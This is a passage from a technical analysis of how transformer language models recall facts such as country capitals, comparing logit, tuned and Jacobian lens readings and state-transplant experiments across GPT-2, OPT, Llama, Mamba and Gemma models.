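Lv and colleagues list layers for prompts without worked examples. The table below adds the Poland example and two layers from Llama-2 7B, a 2023 model from Meta. Layer numbers start at 0. Depth is the share of layers completed after the listed layer has run, so layer 19 in a 24-layer model has a depth of 20/24, or 83%. The cosine measures how well the constant part of that layer's FFN output aligns with the direction from the country to the capital.

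| Model | Layers | What happens | Layer | Depth | Cosine |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 Small | 12 | Capital first overtakes country | 10 | 92% | 0.946 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 24 | Capital first overtakes country | 15 | 67% | 0.661 |
| GPT-2 Medium, one-shot Poland prompt | 24 | Top token changes to "Warsaw" | 19 | 83% | – |
| GPT-2 Large | 36 | Capital first overtakes country, slightly | 22 | 64% | – |
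| GPT-2 Large | 36 | Country's probability drops sharply | 27 | 78% | 0.821 |
| Llama-2 7B | 32 | Country appears, FFN pushes towards capital | 19 | 63% | 0.882 |
| Llama-2 7B | 32 | Country falls, capital rises | 22 | 72% | 0.772 |

All of these events happen in the last 40% of the network, but "two-thirds" is too precise a description of their depth. In GPT-2 Small, the capital overtakes the country at layer 10, whereas two-thirds depth would be layer 7. The depth also depends on the relation. For products and their developers, Lv and colleagues place function application in GPT-2 Small at layer 8, or 75% depth.

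The two results for GPT-2 Medium are four layers apart. The switch happens later with the one-shot prompt, which is unexpected because worked examples usually make the country and the capital appear in earlier layers.

This is probably partly because the two groups measured different things. Merullo and colleagues' layer table shows the top token on a single prompt. Lv and colleagues compared the average probabilities of two words, and either can overtake the other while a third word ranks first. Their prompts are also unfinished sentences, not questions, and none is about Poland.

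The capital's average probability can also pass the country's at a layer where the country is still more probable on most prompts. Suppose that, at some layer, the capital has a probability of 60% and the country 10% on one prompt, while the capital has 5% and the country 25% on each of two others. The capital then leads on average, by 23% to 20%, although the country leads on two of the three prompts.

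### Which rule should date function application?

GPT-2 Large has two candidate layers because Lv and colleagues used two rules. In the smaller models, they took the first layer where the capital's probability exceeds the country's. In GPT-2 Large that is layer 22, but the two probabilities stay close until layer 27. They therefore propose looking around the layer where the probabilities begin to diverge significantly, and choose layer 27.

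They don't define "significantly", and their choice of layer 27 also relied on the cosine, which is highest there. This makes the 0.821 weaker evidence that the FFN applies the function at that layer. A single random direction would reach 0.821 about 19% of the time, but the best of eight would reach it about 82% of the time. (Both percentages are too high if the cosine is an average over country–capital pairs, as it seems to be.) The same concern applies to the 0.661 in GPT-2 Medium, the highest of that model's 24 layers, although the first overtaking, which doesn't depend on the cosine, occurs at the same layer.

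In Llama-2 7B, the cosine is an unreliable guide to the layer where function application happens. In the base model, it is 0.882 at layer 19 and 0.772 at layer 22. In the chat version, which Meta made by training the base model further on dialogue, it is 0.816 and 0.864 at the same layers. Choosing the layer with the highest cosine would therefore place function application at layer 19 in the base model and layer 22 in the chat version, although Lv and colleagues describe the same sequence of events in both.

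It would be better to track the capital's lead over the country on each prompt:

$$D_\ell = z_\ell(\text{capital}) - z_\ell(\text{country}) = \ln\frac{p_\ell(\text{capital})}{p_\ell(\text{country})}$$

Here z is the logit and p the probability after layer ℓ. The first-overtaking rule picks the layer where D becomes positive, and the divergence rule picks, roughly, the layer where D rises fastest. Suppose, with invented numbers, that D in GPT-2 Large rose from −2 to 0.2 at layer 22, stayed there, and rose to 2.5 at layer 27. The two layers would each account for about half of the change, so naming only one would be misleading.

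The first layer after which D stays positive seems the best choice for the depth of function application, because it is closest to the definition of that stage as a change of prediction and is unaffected by brief, narrow leads. It should be reported with its distribution over prompts. In GPT-2 Large, the flat stretch between layers 22 and 27 could mean that the two words are nearly tied on every prompt, or that about half of the prompts have already switched. A near tie on every prompt would be hard to describe as an abrupt step, but if half of the prompts have switched, each prompt could still switch abruptly.

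### OPT-1.3B: the argument arrives, but the next FFN favours "not"

In OPT-1.3B, which has 24 layers, Lv and colleagues found that the country reaches the last position at layer 19, and that head 15 of that layer is the first influential head to carry it there. This part of the account therefore holds in OPT-1.3B.

The next step doesn't follow the pattern at the layer they examined, layer 20. They used the prompt "Therefore, it is correct to state that the capital of England is" and decoded the stream on either side of the FFN:

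| Token | Before the FFN | After the FFN |
| --- | --- | --- |
| England | 67.40% | 74.40% |
| London | 4.17% | 3.21% |
| not | 1.32% | 4.97% |

The FFN's intercept has a cosine similarity of 0.778 with the direction from "England" to "not", but only 0.1 with the direction from "England" to "London". Lv and colleagues conclude that the FFN replaces "England" with a safe continuation and boosts "London" only as a by-product.

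They write that "London" rises and "England" falls, but the table above shows the opposite. Swapping the columns doesn't help, because "not" would then fall. The printed order is probably right, since it fits the cosine, with "not" gaining 1.2 logits relative to "England" while "London" loses 0.4. If so, this FFN moves the model slightly away from the capital.

"England" still has about three-quarters of the probability after layer 20, so function application hasn't happened by then on this prompt. A later layer might apply the function, or the model might never reach "London" without an example. One prompt and one layer aren't enough to show that OPT-1.3B lacks the stage, but they do show that the FFN just after the country's arrival needn't produce the capital.

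### Llama-2 7B: the first two stages overlap

Llama-2 7B is closer to the GPT-2 pattern. In both versions, the country's probability first jumps at layer 19, and heads in layers 19 and 21 copy the country's name to the last position. The FFNs of layers 19 and 22 then push towards the capital, judging by the cosines.

But the stages overlap. The country first becomes prominent in layer 19, where the FFN already pushes towards the capital, and a head in layer 21 still delivers the country. Merullo and colleagues worried that a model with few layers might fit argument formation into a single layer. This model has 32 layers, yet part of function application happens in the same layer where the argument arrives, so greater depth doesn't guarantee that the stages will be separate.

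The two versions are useful to compare because they share an architecture and most of their training. The stages occur at the same layers after dialogue training, but the final probability of the capital rises from 29.11% to 76.60%. Lv and colleagues suggest that people prefer a direct answer to a safe continuation, and that training on human preferences teaches the model to answer directly. They didn't test this explanation.

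### Llama 3, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have directly repeated the 2023 measurement in Llama 3, Qwen, Gemma, a mixture-of-experts model or a state-space model. A direct replication would track the ranks of both the argument and the answer at the last position, on questions that require a single fact. Each newer study changes at least one of these conditions.

The closest study for single facts is *Promote, Suppress, Iterate* (Yan and Jia, 2025). Yan and Jia asked Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct to list three cities in a country, three songs by an artist or three films with an actor. Using prompts where the model got all three answers right, they decoded the output of each layer's attention heads and FFN separately. In the middle layers, attention raises the logit of the country, artist or actor and hardly affects the logits of the answers. From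 the middle layers on, the FFNs raise the logits of all three answers much more than attention does.

The components divide the work as they do in GPT-2. This also bears on the claim that the stages occur only in one-to-one relations, because the relation between actors and films is many-to-many and attention still brings in the actor's name. But Yan and Jia measured what each component adds, not the running total. The actor's name could gain a few logits in the middle layers without ever ranking near the top, so their results don't show that argument formation, as defined in 2023, occurs.

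For other Llama models, the results concern a different word or different positions. Lu and colleagues found that in Llama-3.2-3B the correct English answer most often ranked first at layer 21 of 28, about three-quarters of the way through, but the word they tracked before the answer was the relation, not the argument. Khandelwal and Pavlick tracked the argument in Llama 3 and in OLMo 2, an open model family. They used its best rank across all the query's tokens, including the argument's own, so a high rank doesn't show that anything moved the argument to the last position.

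*MicroLens* (2026) examines the last position in Gemma-3-4B-it on questions such as what the capital of the state containing Dallas is. Using the logit lens and a second method, it finds that "Texas" enters the top five words at layer 23 and "Austin" at layer 26, about three-quarters of the way through the model's 34 layers. Being in the top five is a weaker condition than ranking first. The model also has to recall "Texas", whereas "Poland" is in the prompt.

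*Memory vs. Context?* (2026) used the logit lens on several model families, including Qwen3, to compare a memorised answer with a conflicting one from the prompt. In every family, the two answers separated decisively only in the second half of the network. This is consistent with function application happening late, but it doesn't show whether argument formation came first.

*Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) reports that blocking the early FFNs damaged recall most in GPT models and Llama-3.1-8B, while blocking the early attention layers did so in Llama-3.2-3B and most Qwen models. If Merullo and colleagues are right that argument formation appears when the early layers haven't already added the fact to the subject's vector, these differences could change which prompts show it. Because the two Llama models differ, a result from one model may not hold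 for the rest of its family.

The term "argument" can mean something else in newer work. *Functional Abstraction of Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models* (2025) also describes recall as a function, but places the input at the subject's tokens in layers 0 to 14 and the output at the final token in layers 15 to 31. On this account, a model could have an argument and a function without the argument ever ranking first at the final token.

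Comparisons of depth also need answers of the same type and token count. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* found that the correct word passes a given rank threshold at around layer 15 for facts, compared with layer 5 for function words such as "the". It also found that the first token of a multi-token answer was harder to recall than a single-token answer. Tokenizers split names differently, so two models could reach the same capital at different depths partly because one tokenizer splits its name into two tokens.

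### Mixture-of-experts and state-space models

In a mixture-of-experts model, each layer has several FFNs, called experts, and a router chooses which of them process each token. Function application, such as the step from country to capital, may therefore be spread over experts that other prompts don't use. *Decoding Knowledge Attribution in Mixture-of-Experts* (2025) lists the five experts that Mixtral, a 32-layer model, selects most often for each relation. For eight of these relations, all the listed experts are in layers 18 to 31, the same part of the network as the FFNs that matter in Llama-2 7B.

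However, frequent selection doesn't show that an expert supplies the answer. Removing the ten most-used experts lowered the answer's mean reciprocal rank by at most 0.07 for six of the eight relations. For the other two, it fell from 0.74 to 0.56 in one case and rose from 0.35 to 0.58 in the other. The remaining experts may be able to do the same work, or the removed ones may have been doing something unrelated to the fact.

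State-space models such as Mamba have no attention heads, so the country can't reach the last position in the way it does in GPT-2. Instead, they carry information forward in a running state that they update at each token. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) used activation patching to find where that information matters. Up to layer 46 of 64, the vector at the subject's last token strongly affects the answer. After that, the answer depends almost entirely on the vector at the end of the prompt. This shift occurs 73% of the way through the model, close to the crossings in the table, but patching doesn't show whether the country or the answer reaches the end of the prompt.

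*Density Field State Space Models* (2026) applied the logit lens to Mamba-2 on prompts about capitals and found that the correct capital stalls at rank 3 to 5. The readable words at layer 33 are "located", "situated" and "location", similar to the "located" that ranked first in GPT-2 Small when the prompt ended in "France's capital is". A classifier could already identify the type of question with 94% accuracy at layer 3, where the decoded words were meaningless. Because Mamba-2 fails to rank the capital first on these prompts, they can't show how it gets from a country to a capital when it succeeds.

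## Could the stages be an effect of how the layers are read?

The layer table for Poland and the X-shaped plots both come from the logit lens, which scores words from a middle layer's vector using the readout trained for the last layer. If that readout doesn't suit the middle layers, "Poland" might lead at layers 15 to 18 only because of the lens. The plots are open to further doubt because they average over many prompts and follow only two words.

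### Why a middle layer can use other coordinates

Training does not require layer 15 to store "Warsaw" along the unembedding vector of "Warsaw", as long as the later layers turn whatever it stores into the right final vector.

Belrose and colleagues describe two ways this distorts the logit lens. The later layers may add nearly the same vector on every prompt, which the lens omits because it sets their whole output to zero. The directions in which the hidden states vary also change with depth. In the open model Pythia 12B, the covariance matrices of two layers' hidden states are less alike the further apart the layers are, often with a sharp change at the last layer.

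A toy example shows how this could produce a false argument stage. Suppose the stream has two dimensions, the unembedding vectors are (1, 0) for "Poland" and (0, 1) for "Warsaw", and a middle layer holds h = (2, 1). The logit lens scores "Poland" at 2 and "Warsaw" at 1. Now suppose the remaining layers act on h like the matrix

$$J = \begin{pmatrix} 0.6 & -0.8 \\ 0.8 & 0.6 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad Jh = \begin{pmatrix} 0.4 \\ 2.2 \end{pmatrix}$$

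which is a rotation by 53 degrees. "Warsaw" wins at the end. One could say that the layer already held "Warsaw" in rotated coordinates and the lens misread it, or that it held "Poland" and the later layers converted it. The arithmetic is the same either way.

If the conversion were only a change of coordinates, it would apply to all text, and the late layers would turn "Poland" into "Warsaw" even when nobody had asked for a capital. GPT-2 Medium doesn't seem to do this. On the repeating nonsense prompt from the transplant experiment, the unmodified model brings "China" to the top and outputs "China". This favours the account in which the conversion depends on the question.

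### The tuned lens

Belrose and colleagues correct the logit lens with a separate linear map and constant for each layer:

$$\text{TunedLens}_\ell(h_\ell) = \text{LogitLens}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell)$$

The matrix A_ℓ converts layer ℓ's coordinates into those of the last layer, and the vector b_ℓ stands in for the constant that the later layers add. Belrose and colleagues leave the model unchanged and train only A_ℓ and b_ℓ, starting from the identity, to minimise the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the lens's distribution and the model's final distribution on ordinary text. Because the target is the model's own output and not the correct next word, training does not reward the lens for learning facts that the model lacks.

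The tuned lens predicts the next token much better than the logit lens at every depth they tested. They also report where the logit lens fails:

| Model they tested | What the logit lens shows | Model in the staging studies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 | Reasonable predictions | Same family |
| GPT-Neo 2.7B | Nothing interpretable before layer 21 in their example | None |
| BLOOM 560M | Often the input token, in more than half the layers | BLOOM 176B |
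| OPT 125M | Often the input token, in more than half the layers | OPT-1.3B |

In GPT-Neo, the lens is also biased toward certain words, regardless of the text. In most layers, its distribution averaged over a large sample differs from the model's by 4 to 5 bits. For comparison, the final outputs of Pythia 160M and Pythia 12B differ by 0.0068 bits on the same measure.

A fixed bias of this kind might explain why "St" ranks first at layer 14 of GPT-2 Medium with either worked example and when the prompt states the capital. But it can't explain the argument's average curve, because a different country's name rises on each prompt.

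### What this means for BLOOM and OPT

The failure in BLOOM and OPT would hide an argument stage rather than create one. The input token at the last position is a colon in the capital and colour prompts, "I" in the verb prompts and "is" in most of Lv and colleagues' prompts. If that token ranked first, the argument could rank second at best, and its reciprocal rank could not exceed 0.5. Argument formation would then be missing under the top-token definition, even if the country's name had reached the last position.

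So the rise of the argument in BLOOM is probably real, but the height of its curve and the layer where the curves cross are less reliable than in GPT-2. Belrose and colleagues measured a BLOOM model about 300 times smaller than the one in the staging study, so the failure may be milder or worse at the larger size.

In OPT-1.3B, the top word before the FFN of layer 20 was "England", at 67%, so the lens wasn't returning the input token there. The finding that this FFN favours "not" over "London" is less secure, because it depends on the cosine between the FFN's intercept and the unembedding vectors, which may not be the right directions at layer 20 of 24.

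### Why the tuned lens could miss the argument

Redrawing the X-shaped plots with the tuned lens would not settle whether the stages are an effect of how the layers are read. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) compares lenses on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, using prompts that require an unspoken intermediate word. On a prompt where the model has to think of Mars to answer "red", the tuned lens shows "red" from 38% of the way through the network, with "Mars" only lower in its ranking. The logit lens shows "Mars" and then "red", but only in later layers.

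The tuned lens is trained to predict the model's final output, so anything in the stream that helps predict "red" pushes it towards "red". Gurnee and colleagues found that, in the first third of the network, the lens's matrix is close to the identity and its advantage over the logit lens comes almost entirely from the constant b_ℓ, which is the same on every prompt.

On the Poland question, a tuned lens might therefore show "Warsaw" at layer 15, where the logit lens shows "Poland". That alone wouldn't mean the argument stage is an artefact. If "Poland" still led at layer 15, the evidence for the stage would be much stronger, because the tuned lens's training favours "Warsaw".

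### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee and colleagues built a lens that doesn't train on the model's output. A Jacobian is a matrix that gives the change in every number of one vector when each number of another changes slightly. For each layer ℓ they compute

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{t,\; t' \ge t,\; \text{prompt}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,t}}\right]$$

Here h_{ℓ,t} is the vector at layer ℓ and position t, and h_{final,t'} is the last layer's vector at the same position or a later one. The average is over 1,000 text sequences of 128 tokens. The Jacobian lens multiplies a middle-layer vector by J_ℓ, then applies the usual normalisation and unembedding. The logit lens is the special case in which J_ℓ is the identity.

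Averaging over texts matters for the coordinate problem above. A conversion that the model performs only when a prompt asks for a capital contributes little to the average, so J_ℓ mostly captures changes that later layers make in all contexts.

The lens includes a vector's effects on the output at later positions (t' ≥ t), so a word scores highly if the vector tends to make the model produce it at any point from there on, even if it isn't the next word. The vector at "Poland", for example, affects the output several tokens later because attention heads copy from it. This makes the lens good at finding words that later tokens will use. On six sets of prompts with known intermediate words, it recovered those words more often than the logit lens did, and the tuned lens recovered them least often.

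The same property makes it a poor tool for finding when function application happens. Through most of the network, it matches the model's next word less well than the logit lens does. At the last position, it might also rank "Poland" highly because the model is likely to mention Poland after giving the answer. Gurnee and colleagues also tried a variant that counts only the effect on the same position, which would suit this question better.

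The two lenses look for a word w in different directions. The logit lens uses the unembedding vector u_w, and the Jacobian lens uses J_ℓᵀu_w. *MicroLens* measured the average cosine between the two over 203 words in Gemma-3-4B-it, which has 34 layers:

| Layer | Cosine |
| --- | --- |
| 8 | 0.06 |
| 20 | 0.31 |
| 27 | 0.51 |
| 33 | 0.79 |

Two random directions in this model's 2,560 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02 in magnitude, so the two lenses hardly agree at layer 8. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, the cosine is near zero in the first third of the network but reaches about 0.7 at 58% depth, much earlier than in Gemma.

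The logit lens may still be right at the last position despite a low cosine. *MicroLens* also tested whether adding a word's direction to the vector there would make the model output that word. With the logit lens's direction for another country's capital, this worked on at least 90% of 79 items from layer 7 onwards. With the Jacobian lens's direction, it worked that often only from layer 28. So in this model, adding a word's unembedding vector can make the model output that word long before the late layers.

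This gives limited support for reading the last position with the logit lens, as Merullo and colleagues did. The added vector was as long as the whole vector at that position, and the edit's success doesn't show that the model itself stores words this way.

*MicroLens* loads ready-made Jacobian lenses for GPT-2, so redrawing the Poland table with one should take little work. The most likely change is that "Poland" would appear before layer 15. On questions that chain two facts, the intermediate word appeared at the last position a couple of layers earlier with the Jacobian lens than with the logit lens. The layer where argument formation starts is therefore less certain than whether it comes before the answer.

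### Which prompts and readings go into the curves

The curves include only correct answers, so they can't show whether argument formation is more common when the model succeeds. Suppose the argument ranks first at some layer on 62 of the roughly 82 colour prompts that GPT-2 Medium gets right and on 90 of the 118 that it gets wrong. That is about 76% of each group, so argument formation would not help predict whether the model answers correctly. If the share were 76% among successes and 20% among failures, argument formation would look important, but the published plot would be the same.

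Taking readings only after the FFN hides how much of each change comes from attention. Suppose "Warsaw" trails "Poland" by 1.5 logits at the start of layer 19, attention adds 1.3 to its relative score, and the FFN adds 0.7. A reading after the FFN shows "Warsaw" ahead by 0.5. An extra reading between the two steps shows "Poland" still ahead by 0.2, so the switch is attributed to the FFN even though attention contributed 65% of the change. The actual extra reading at layer 19 has the same limitation, since it shows only which step put the answer ahead.

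A lens is also limited to scoring single tokens. For South Korea, a curve that follows the first token tracks "South", which also begins South Africa. If an attention head copies from the last token of the name, the score for "Korea" would rise and the curve would miss it. Merullo and colleagues saw a related effect when they added the uppercasing vector to 200 words. Capitalised forms that the tokenizer splits became much less probable than single-token ones. The Jacobian lens has the same limitation, since its standard form has one direction per vocabulary token.

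### An X from half the prompts, or from none

The averaged curves also don't show how many prompts go through the stages. In the invented example below, one set of 100 prompts has 50 that pass through the argument and 50 that go straight from an unrelated word to the answer. In a second set of 100, the argument never ranks first. The entries are reciprocal ranks, and the answer's curve is the same in every group.

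| Layer | Argument, 50 staged prompts | Argument, 50 direct prompts | Mean of these 100 | Argument, 100 prompts that never rank it first | Answer, all groups |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 14 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| 16 | 1.00 | 0.02 | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.02 |
| 18 | 1.00 | 0.02 | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| 19 | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.26 | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| 21 | 0.25 | 0.02 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 1.00 |

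Both sets produce the same X-shaped pattern, with the crossing between layers 18 and 19. Half the prompts in the first set go through argument formation, but none in the second do, because another word ranks first and the argument ranks second. Counting the prompts where the argument ranks first at layer 16 would give 50 for the first set and 0 for the second.

Averaging over prompts also blurs the timing. If every prompt switched to the answer in one step, but a quarter of them did so at each of layers 17 to 20, the answer's average curve would climb over four layers. A gradual slope in the plots is therefore no evidence against abrupt function application. Similar plots for two models also don't imply that similar shares of their prompts go through the stages.

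### Would another word from the prompt rise too?

The Poland prompt also names France. If "France" rose as high as "Poland" in the middle layers, the curve would reflect a tendency to promote any country named in the prompt. The published averages can't rule this out. "France" never ranks first on the Poland prompt, but it could have come second.

The official-language task is a better check, and the countries hardly rise in it. If the lens favoured countries, or if the model always copied every country to the last position, they should have risen there too.

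*MicroLens* ran a different type of control on its two-hop questions, following a state from another question, such as California when the right state was Texas. At the last position, this wrong state reached the top five on at most 16% of questions at any layer. That rules out a general rise in the ranking of state names, but it doesn't test copying, because California wasn't in the prompt.

A separate experiment on ordering puzzles used another item named in the puzzle as the control. This item ranked first in the lens reading at one or more positions in the question on 16 to 20% of the puzzles, compared with 5 to 7% for the right answer. So a word can rank first just by being mentioned. But this count covers every position in the question, including the word's own, while the argument curves use only the last position.

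Besides "France", a plot for capitals could include a country that the prompt doesn't mention, to show how far country names rise in general. "Paris", the capital in the worked example, would be a useful control for the answer's curve, because one head in GPT-2 Small attends strongly to it.

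## Does the last position need the argument before it can give the answer?

The transplants in GPT-2 Medium show that an FFN's output can change the top token at the last position from "China" to "Beijing", but not that the model needs a country there to answer an ordinary question. The model might copy "Poland" to the last position and still get "Warsaw" in another way.

*Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) proposed such a route a month before the three-stage preprint appeared. In this account, the model retrieves facts about Poland at the word "Poland" itself, and attention heads then carry the answer to the end of the prompt.

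### Finding the fact at the subject's own token

Geva and colleagues studied GPT-2 XL and GPT-J. For each model, they used about 1,200 queries it answers correctly, such as "Beats Music is owned by", where the answer is "Apple". In a band of neighbouring layers, they blocked the last position from attending to certain earlier tokens and measured how much the answer's probability fell.

Blocking the subject's tokens in the middle and upper layers lowered the probability by up to 60%. Blocking the other tokens, which express the relation, lowered it by 35% to 45%, and the effect came in earlier layers. So the last position takes in the relation first and something from the subject later. The order was the same whether the subject came before or after the relation in the prompt.

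To see what the subject's last token encodes by then, Geva and colleagues decoded its vector with the logit lens. They measured what share of the 50 highest-ranked words, leaving out common ones, also occur in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. For "Iron Man", the list includes "Marvel", "Avenger" and "Stark". The share rises through the layers to nearly 50%, a process they call subject enrichment. Switching off ten consecutive early FFNs at this position reduced the share by about 88%, while switching off attention reduced it by less than 30%.

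The measure is generous because it counts related words even when they aren't facts about the subject. The list for Sukarno, Indonesia's first president, includes "Jakarta" and "Indonesia" but also "Bangkok" and "Thailand". A high share shows that the vector points towards the right topic, but a head must still select the right word from it.

The evidence that heads do this comes from decoding each layer's attention output at the last position on its own. For 68.2% of the queries in GPT-2 XL, the top word of that output matched the model's final answer in at least one layer, compared with 31.3% for FFN outputs. When the attention output matched, the answer ranked only about 1,000th on average at the subject's token, so the heads did more than pass on that token's top word.

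In this process, "Beats" does not need to rank highly at the last position. The vector there encodes that the answer should be an owner, a head reads the vector at "Beats Music", and the head's output favours "Apple". The logit lens would then show an unrelated word followed directly by the answer. This fits the nationality and official-language tasks in GPT-2 Medium, where the model is usually right but the argument's rank hardly rises.

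But the account doesn't cover the 31.8% of queries in which no attention output decoded to the answer. In those, several outputs might each have raised the answer's score a little, or an FFN might have made it the top prediction, as in the three-stage account. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* reports that recall depends more on attention in most Qwen models, so enrichment by early FFNs may also matter less there.

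*Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall* gives more recent support to the idea that heads fetch from the subject. Changing the relation in a question changed which heads read from the subject's last token far more than changing the year did. The heads whose reading depended most on the relation also helped produce the answer.

### Adding up partial answers

A 2024 study by Chughtai and co-authors, described in a survey by Ferrando and colleagues, found that several kinds of head contribute to the answer. Some promote facts about the subject regardless of the question, others promote possible answers to the question regardless of the subject, and a mixed group depends on both. The correct answer ranks highest because all of these heads, along with some later FFNs, promote it.

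Some invented contributions to the logits show how this could work for "The capital of France is":

| Candidate | From heads that read "France" | From heads that read "capital" | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Paris | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| French | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| euro | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Tokyo | 0 | 2 | 2 |

"Paris" gets the highest score even though no component applies a function to "France" at the last position. The fixed part of the layer-10 FFN in GPT-2 Small could play the same role as the "capital" column, since it raises capitals relative to countries by the same amount on every prompt. The experiments on that FFN therefore fit the additive account about as well as they fit function application.

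### The relation takes control first

Geva and colleagues inferred the order of arrival by blocking attention. Agarwal's *Relation Before Entity* measured it by swapping states between prompts in four models of roughly 3 to 8 billion parameters: Llama-3.2-3B, Llama-3-8B, Qwen2.5-3B and Phi-2. The prompts had no worked examples and followed templates such as "The plural of cat is". They covered eight families: capitals, official languages, past tenses, present participles, plurals, opposites, comparatives and chemical symbols.

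Each test took the vector at the last position of one prompt, the donor, and put it in the same place and layer of another, the receiver. Two kinds of pair separate the relation from the entity, which is Agarwal's term for what the three-stage account calls the argument:

- **Relation transfer.** The receiver asks for the capital of France and the donor for the language of France. The transfer succeeds if the output becomes "French".
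- **Entity transfer.** The receiver asks for the capital of France and the donor for the capital of Japan. The transfer succeeds if the output becomes "Tokyo".

Agarwal defined the onset of each kind of control as the first tested layer where the success rate passes 40% and stays above 40% at the next tested layer.

| Model | Layers | Relation onset | Entity onset | Gap at 40% | Gap at a 50% threshold |
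| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 28 | 6 | 18 | 12 | 4 |
| Llama-3-8B | 32 | 10 | 20 | 10 | 6 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 36 | 16 | 32 | 16 | 10 |
| Phi-2 | 32 | 14 | 24 | 10 | 6 |

The paper describes the gaps between the relation's onset and the entity's as 10 to 16 "tested layers", but these are differences in layer number, and Agarwal tested every other layer, so the gaps are five to eight tested steps. The relation comes first in all four models at every threshold from 20% to 50%, but the size of the gap depends heavily on the threshold. In Llama-3.2-3B, raising the threshold from 40% to 50% moves the relation's onset from layer 6 to layer 14, while the entity's stays at layer 18.

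A relation transfer might appear to succeed because the donor's state already contains the donor's answer, which the receiver then outputs without applying any relation. To check this, Agarwal used the language of Japan as the donor and the capital of France as the receiver. An output of "French" would mean that the state carried only the relation, and "Japanese" would mean that it carried the donor's answer. At the layer where relation-only transfer peaked, it succeeded in 79% to 86% of cases, depending on the model, and the donor's answer appeared in at most 11%.

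This is good evidence that, in the middle layers, the last position holds a request such as "language of" that does not yet include a country. The donor's prompt never mentions France, so the later layers must get it from the receiver's prompt.

A further experiment put the two signals in conflict and classified the output as the original answer, the donor's relation applied to the receiver's entity, or the donor's answer. The donor's relation applied to the receiver's entity was the most common output in the middle layers, and the donor's answer was the most common in the late ones. In each model, this change came within two layers of the entity onset. Agarwal treats the agreement between this experiment and the wrong-entity control as convergent evidence. But as the paper describes them, both used the same kind of prompt pair, so they should agree almost by construction.

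The three stages are consistent with the relation reaching the last position early and taking effect in later layers. However, by the time the country arrives there, the state may already contain what the later layers need to convert it into the answer.

### Availability at the entity's token

To test whether the entity takes control late because the model is slow to process it, Agarwal compared two transplants on 83 pairs of prompts with the same relation and different entities. One replaced the state at the entity's own token, such as "France", and the other replaced the state at the last position.

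In the early layers, replacing the state at the entity's token produced the donor's answer 90% to 100% of the time, while replacing the state at the last position did so about 2.4% of the time, which would be two of 83 pairs. In the late layers, the rates were 2% to 4% at the entity's token and 88% to 97% at the last position.

Swapping the vector for "France" with the vector for "Japan" is almost guaranteed to work in the first layers, because it is nearly the same as retyping the prompt. The layer where the swap stops working is more informative. This happens at about layers 18 to 20 in Llama-3.2-3B and at about layer 32 in Qwen2.5-3B, which matches the entity onsets. By then, the model has already moved whatever it needs from the country's token to other positions.

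### What exchanging a whole state can't show

The entity onset tells us when the last position's state can determine the answer, but not what the state contains. Suppose the state from "The capital of Japan is" contains one of the following, and we put it into a question about France:

| Contents of the transplanted state | Output in "The capital of France is" | Output in "The official language of France is" |
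| --- | --- | --- |
| "capital of", with no country | Paris | Paris |
| Japan and "capital of" | Tokyo | Tokyo |
| Tokyo | Tokyo | Tokyo |

The experiments rule out the first case for the late layers, but they can't distinguish a state that holds Japan and the relation from one that already holds "Tokyo". Changing the receiver doesn't help, because both states lead to "Tokyo" in every prompt where the later layers use them. The two accounts differ on this point. In the three-stage account, Japan reaches the last position before "Tokyo" does, while in Geva and colleagues' account, a head delivers "Tokyo".

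In late layers, a state from an unrelated prompt could also override the receiver's answer, in 92% to 97% of cases at each model's most effective layer. This would be expected if the state held a finished answer, but also if it held a country and a relation not yet converted into an answer.

Agarwal also added vectors to the state instead of replacing it. In Llama-3-8B, adding entity vectors produced the intended answer 16% of the time in the middle layers and 95% in the late ones. But each entity vector was the difference between the states for two prompts with the same relation and different entities. Subtracting the capital-of-France state from the capital-of-Japan state leaves something like Japan minus France, Tokyo minus Paris, or a mixture, so the late success could come entirely from the difference between the two cities.

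An argument stage might fit between layers 18 and 21 of Llama-3.2-3B. The entity takes control at layer 18, and in Lu and colleagues' work on multilingual facts, the correct answer most often ranked first at layer 21. Between those layers, the state could hold a country that the FFNs haven't yet converted into a city, or a city that doesn't yet rank first. The two studies used different facts, so even the size of the interval is uncertain.

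### Replacing Russia with Japan in Gemma-3-4B

*MicroLens* followed the same transition on single facts in the 34-layer Gemma-3-4B-it. Zahedi, Zhu and Wu gave the model five worked examples followed by "Russia", and it answered "Moscow". They then replaced the vector at the "Russia" token with the one at the "Japan" token in an otherwise identical prompt, one layer at a time. The model answered "Tokyo" when they replaced the vector at any layer up to 21, and "Moscow" when they replaced it at layer 22 or later. They call this change the handoff.

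Zahedi, Zhu and Wu conclude that the later tokens already carry the answer after the handoff. The copying experiment supports only the weaker claim that those tokens carry enough information to determine it. They could hold "Russia" and the request for a capital without yet holding "Moscow".

A second edit changed much less of the vector:

$$c = h\cdot \hat d_o, \qquad h' = h - c\,\hat d_o + s\,|c|\,\hat d_n$$

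h is the vector at the country's token, d̂_o and d̂_n are unit vectors for the old and new country, c is the component of h along d̂_o, and s is the strength, set to 2 in this test. The formula removes the part of h along the old country's direction and adds twice as much along the new one's. With directions from the Jacobian lens, the edit produced the new country's capital for 73% of 100 pairs at layer 20. Directions from the logit lens worked for 2% at that layer, and a random edit of the same size worked for none, even at its best layer.

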